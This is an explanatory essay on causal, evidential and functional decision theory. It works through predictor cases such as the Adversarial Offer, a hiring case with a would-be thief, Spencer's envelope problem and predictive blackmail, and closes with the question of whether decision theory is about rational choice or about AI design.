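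The best policy depends on which predictors exist. One reader replied to Schwarz that people often decide whether to give someone power over them by judging that person's character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This gives a job seeker a good reason to want to be honest, but it doesn't show that she should work once she has the job. A causal theorist could use the same reason to advise her to bind herself beforehand.

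Another commenter wondered how much of the case for FDT depends on assuming that people care only about money or pleasure. People who also care about integrity and each other have less need for a special theory to make them cooperate. The hiring case excludes such people by making the worker entirely selfish.

### The Adversarial Offer

A selfish follower of CDT misses out on a job, but she doesn't lose any money she already had. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which someone who follows CDT makes a losing bet that he could have declined.

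In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. They both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no coin or other means of choosing at random. Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing the money, so he can expect

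0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Followers of EDT and FDT keep their money. A follower of CDT reasons that his choice can't affect what is in the boxes. The seller has filled at least one of them, so at least one has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. He expects to gain at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

by buying that box, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

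Lewis's reply is weaker here because the buyer could have kept his dollar, whereas nothing the thief could do after the employer turned her away would have made her richer. It is still true that someone who would decline probably has $3 in each box, and that a buyer never had that opportunity.

In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A follower of CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. This guarantees him a loss, though he could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

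A causal theorist might reply that nobody could predict him well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she can put $2.20 in each box she expects him not to take. He calculates an expected gain of at least $0.10, and she expects to make $0.12. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost against people.

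Tossing a coin would protect the buyer in the original version, but ordinary CDT never gives him a strict preference for tossing it. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she saw one. If the buyer were a computer program whose code she had read, she could predict its choice exactly, unless it had access to real randomness.

Other defenders may say that such cases are irrelevant, or that a person can reasonably judge a choice differently at different times. Followers of EDT also change their minds when they see what is in the boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the change harder to excuse in their own example, because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain it.

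One repair to causal decision theory is to have the buyer follow on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He then refuses to pay the $0.20, but the repair changes nothing in the original offer, where he makes only one decision. Oddly, the repaired theory may also recommend taking one box if someone decides whether to eat a peppermint before a predictor scans her, but both boxes if she has no such decision to make. A worker's honesty could likewise depend on whether she had some trivial decision to make before the interview.

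A more promising repair does not require the buyer to have exact probabilities for what the boxes contain. He judges each option by the least favourable probabilities he considers reasonable. Either box might well be empty, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that leaves him $1,000 richer under any probabilities. Similarly, the worker still steals, because theft brings her 240 more than work whatever the employer predicted. A causal theorist could therefore accept that the Adversarial Offer refutes CDT in its usual form, adopt this repair, and still defend the thief.

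### Whether rational people need protection from themselves

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* starts from a similar case. An envelope contains $40, and two closed boxes contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take box A, he put all $100 in box B, and vice versa. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. A follower of CDT reasons that the two boxes are worth an average of $50, so at least one of them is worth more than the envelope. She takes a box and nearly always finds it empty.

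Suppose she can first take $35 and avoid the problem. She accepts because she knows what she would do otherwise, although she could have had $40 for certain by going on and taking the envelope. Spencer thinks she is right to protect herself, given how she chooses. He thinks her mistake is choosing in a way that she needs protection from, and that a rational person never does this.

He doesn't claim that losing money over a series of choices always shows irrationality. In another of his examples, an agent makes two bets that each seem right at the time but together lose her $15, though a different pair would have won her $25. He thinks both choices may be rational.

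The applicant who binds herself to work pays to remove her option to steal because the employer won't hire her otherwise. If he would hire anyone, she would keep the option, since stealing would make her 240 richer. Like the agent in Spencer's problem, she pays to give up an option, but she isn't protecting herself from a choice that would leave her worse off. The hiring case therefore gives critics a weaker argument than either Spencer's case or the Adversarial Offer.

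### Three kinds of reliability

Critics of CDT sometimes say that its followers are unreliable. This could mean that the theory is bad for those who follow it, that its followers are unsafe to hire, or that they would want to replace the theory. The table shows whether each claim holds for a selfish worker.

| | Good for the worker | Safe for the employer | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Not with a perceptive employer, unless she has bound herself | Only if something besides her theory stops her | Not if she expects people to act on forecasts of her |
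| EDT | The same in the hiring case | The same | Not if she expects to learn the forecast before choosing |
| FDT | Yes, if she judges the employer's accuracy correctly | Only if she thinks he judges her well enough | In the hiring case, but not in every case |

FDT does well on the first test if we judge a worker's prospects from before the interview. A worker who follows FDT gets 60 from an employer who is never wrong, and gets 300 by stealing from one who hires everybody. But she can misjudge the employer. If she thinks he is right 90 per cent of the time when he is only guessing, her policy of working earns her 30 on average, while a policy of stealing would have earned her 150.

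Employers can rely on a follower of FDT less than one might expect. If an employer classifies 80 per cent of applicants correctly, a follower of FDT reckons that theft is the better policy, and he loses 300 if he hires her because he has heard that such people keep their word. To hire her safely, he has to know how good a judge she thinks he is. A follower of CDT will work for any employer, however poor his judgement, if she has bound herself to work or would feel guilty enough about stealing. An employer may therefore learn more from knowing what a worker wants than from knowing her decision theory.

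Yudkowsky stresses stability as a test of a decision theory. CDT fails this test when its followers expect to face a predictor and could gain by changing how they decide. If someone refuses to change because she values causal reasoning for its own sake, Yudkowsky calls that a trivial kind of stability. An applicant who follows evidential decision theory is also unstable in the hiring case. Before she hears the employer's decision, she would pay to commit herself to working, but once she has the job, she would steal if she could.

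A follower of FDT already acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, so she has no reason to change in the hiring case. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes an exception, in which an agent and her exact copy play different roles in a game. A follower of FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it in their paper, takes her role as settled when she chooses. If she had known about the game in advance, she would have preferred a fully updateless theory. The post's author later accepted that the problem may not affect the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, whose followers choose a whole policy.

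A decision theory's stability also depends on what its follower expects to happen to her. A person who thinks that nobody will ever act on a forecast of her choices has no reason to give up CDT, and a follower of FDT would want to give up her theory under a government that tortured people for believing it. Yudkowsky claims only that followers of CDT would want to replace it if they expected problems like these. He does not claim to have shown that CDT is irrational, and he leaves readers to decide what follows.

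### When refusing protects the agent

An employer wants to find someone who will do what he wants, but it is safer to be someone who won't do what a blackmailer wants. Bentham's Bulldog describes a highly reliable predictor who demands $100 from people he expects to pay and leaves everyone else alone.

Suppose the blackmailer carries out his threat against anyone who refuses to pay. The victim then loses 1,000, while paying costs 100. Let a be the probability that he correctly predicts what a person would do. Someone whose policy is to pay loses 100a on average, and someone whose policy is to refuse loses 1,000(1 − a). Refusing is better if a is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

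| Blackmailer's accuracy | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 200 |
| 95% | 95 | 50 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 |

A selfish follower of CDT pays once the blackmailer has approached her, because she would rather lose 100 than 1,000. A blackmailer can therefore rely on her to pay, though an employer can't trust her not to steal. A follower of FDT refuses if she thinks the blackmailer is accurate enough, so an accurate one seldom approaches her. But she pays a blackmailer who is right only 80 per cent of the time. If the threat would cost her 10,000 instead of 1,000, she refuses only if he is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

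The two sides again compare different groups. People who would refuse to pay lose less among everyone a very accurate blackmailer might approach, but those who pay lose less among the people he has actually approached. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it is better to be the kind of person who refuses, but he thinks a victim should pay once the demand arrives. This is Parfit's distinction between a useful disposition and a rational act.

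Gauthier's later test supports the honest worker but not the blackmail victim who refuses to pay. A victim who planned to refuse and now faces a demand will lose 1,000 by refusing, but would have lost only 100 if she had always planned to pay, so the test implies that she should pay. Greene counts this against the test, because a blackmailer who can predict that she will pay has a reason to threaten her.

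### Rational choice and the design of AI

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a decision theory is an account of which choices are rational, and that many defenders of FDT are instead answering a separate question about how best to program an AI. Someone might build a machine that refuses all blackmail and still think that a person facing a blackmailer should pay.

Defenders reject this division of labour. In the post *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's paper, presents FDT as a way to resolve old puzzles about rational action in general. Greene compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents ways of deciding and a scientist who tests them. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that gives good advice to any predictable agent, such as a computer program.

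The two sides could still agree about what kind of agent to build. A causal theorist designing a robot to earn wages would make it honest if perceptive employers were going to inspect it, because its design would affect whether they hired it. But she would deny that, once the robot had the job, its honesty was rational as judged by its own earnings.
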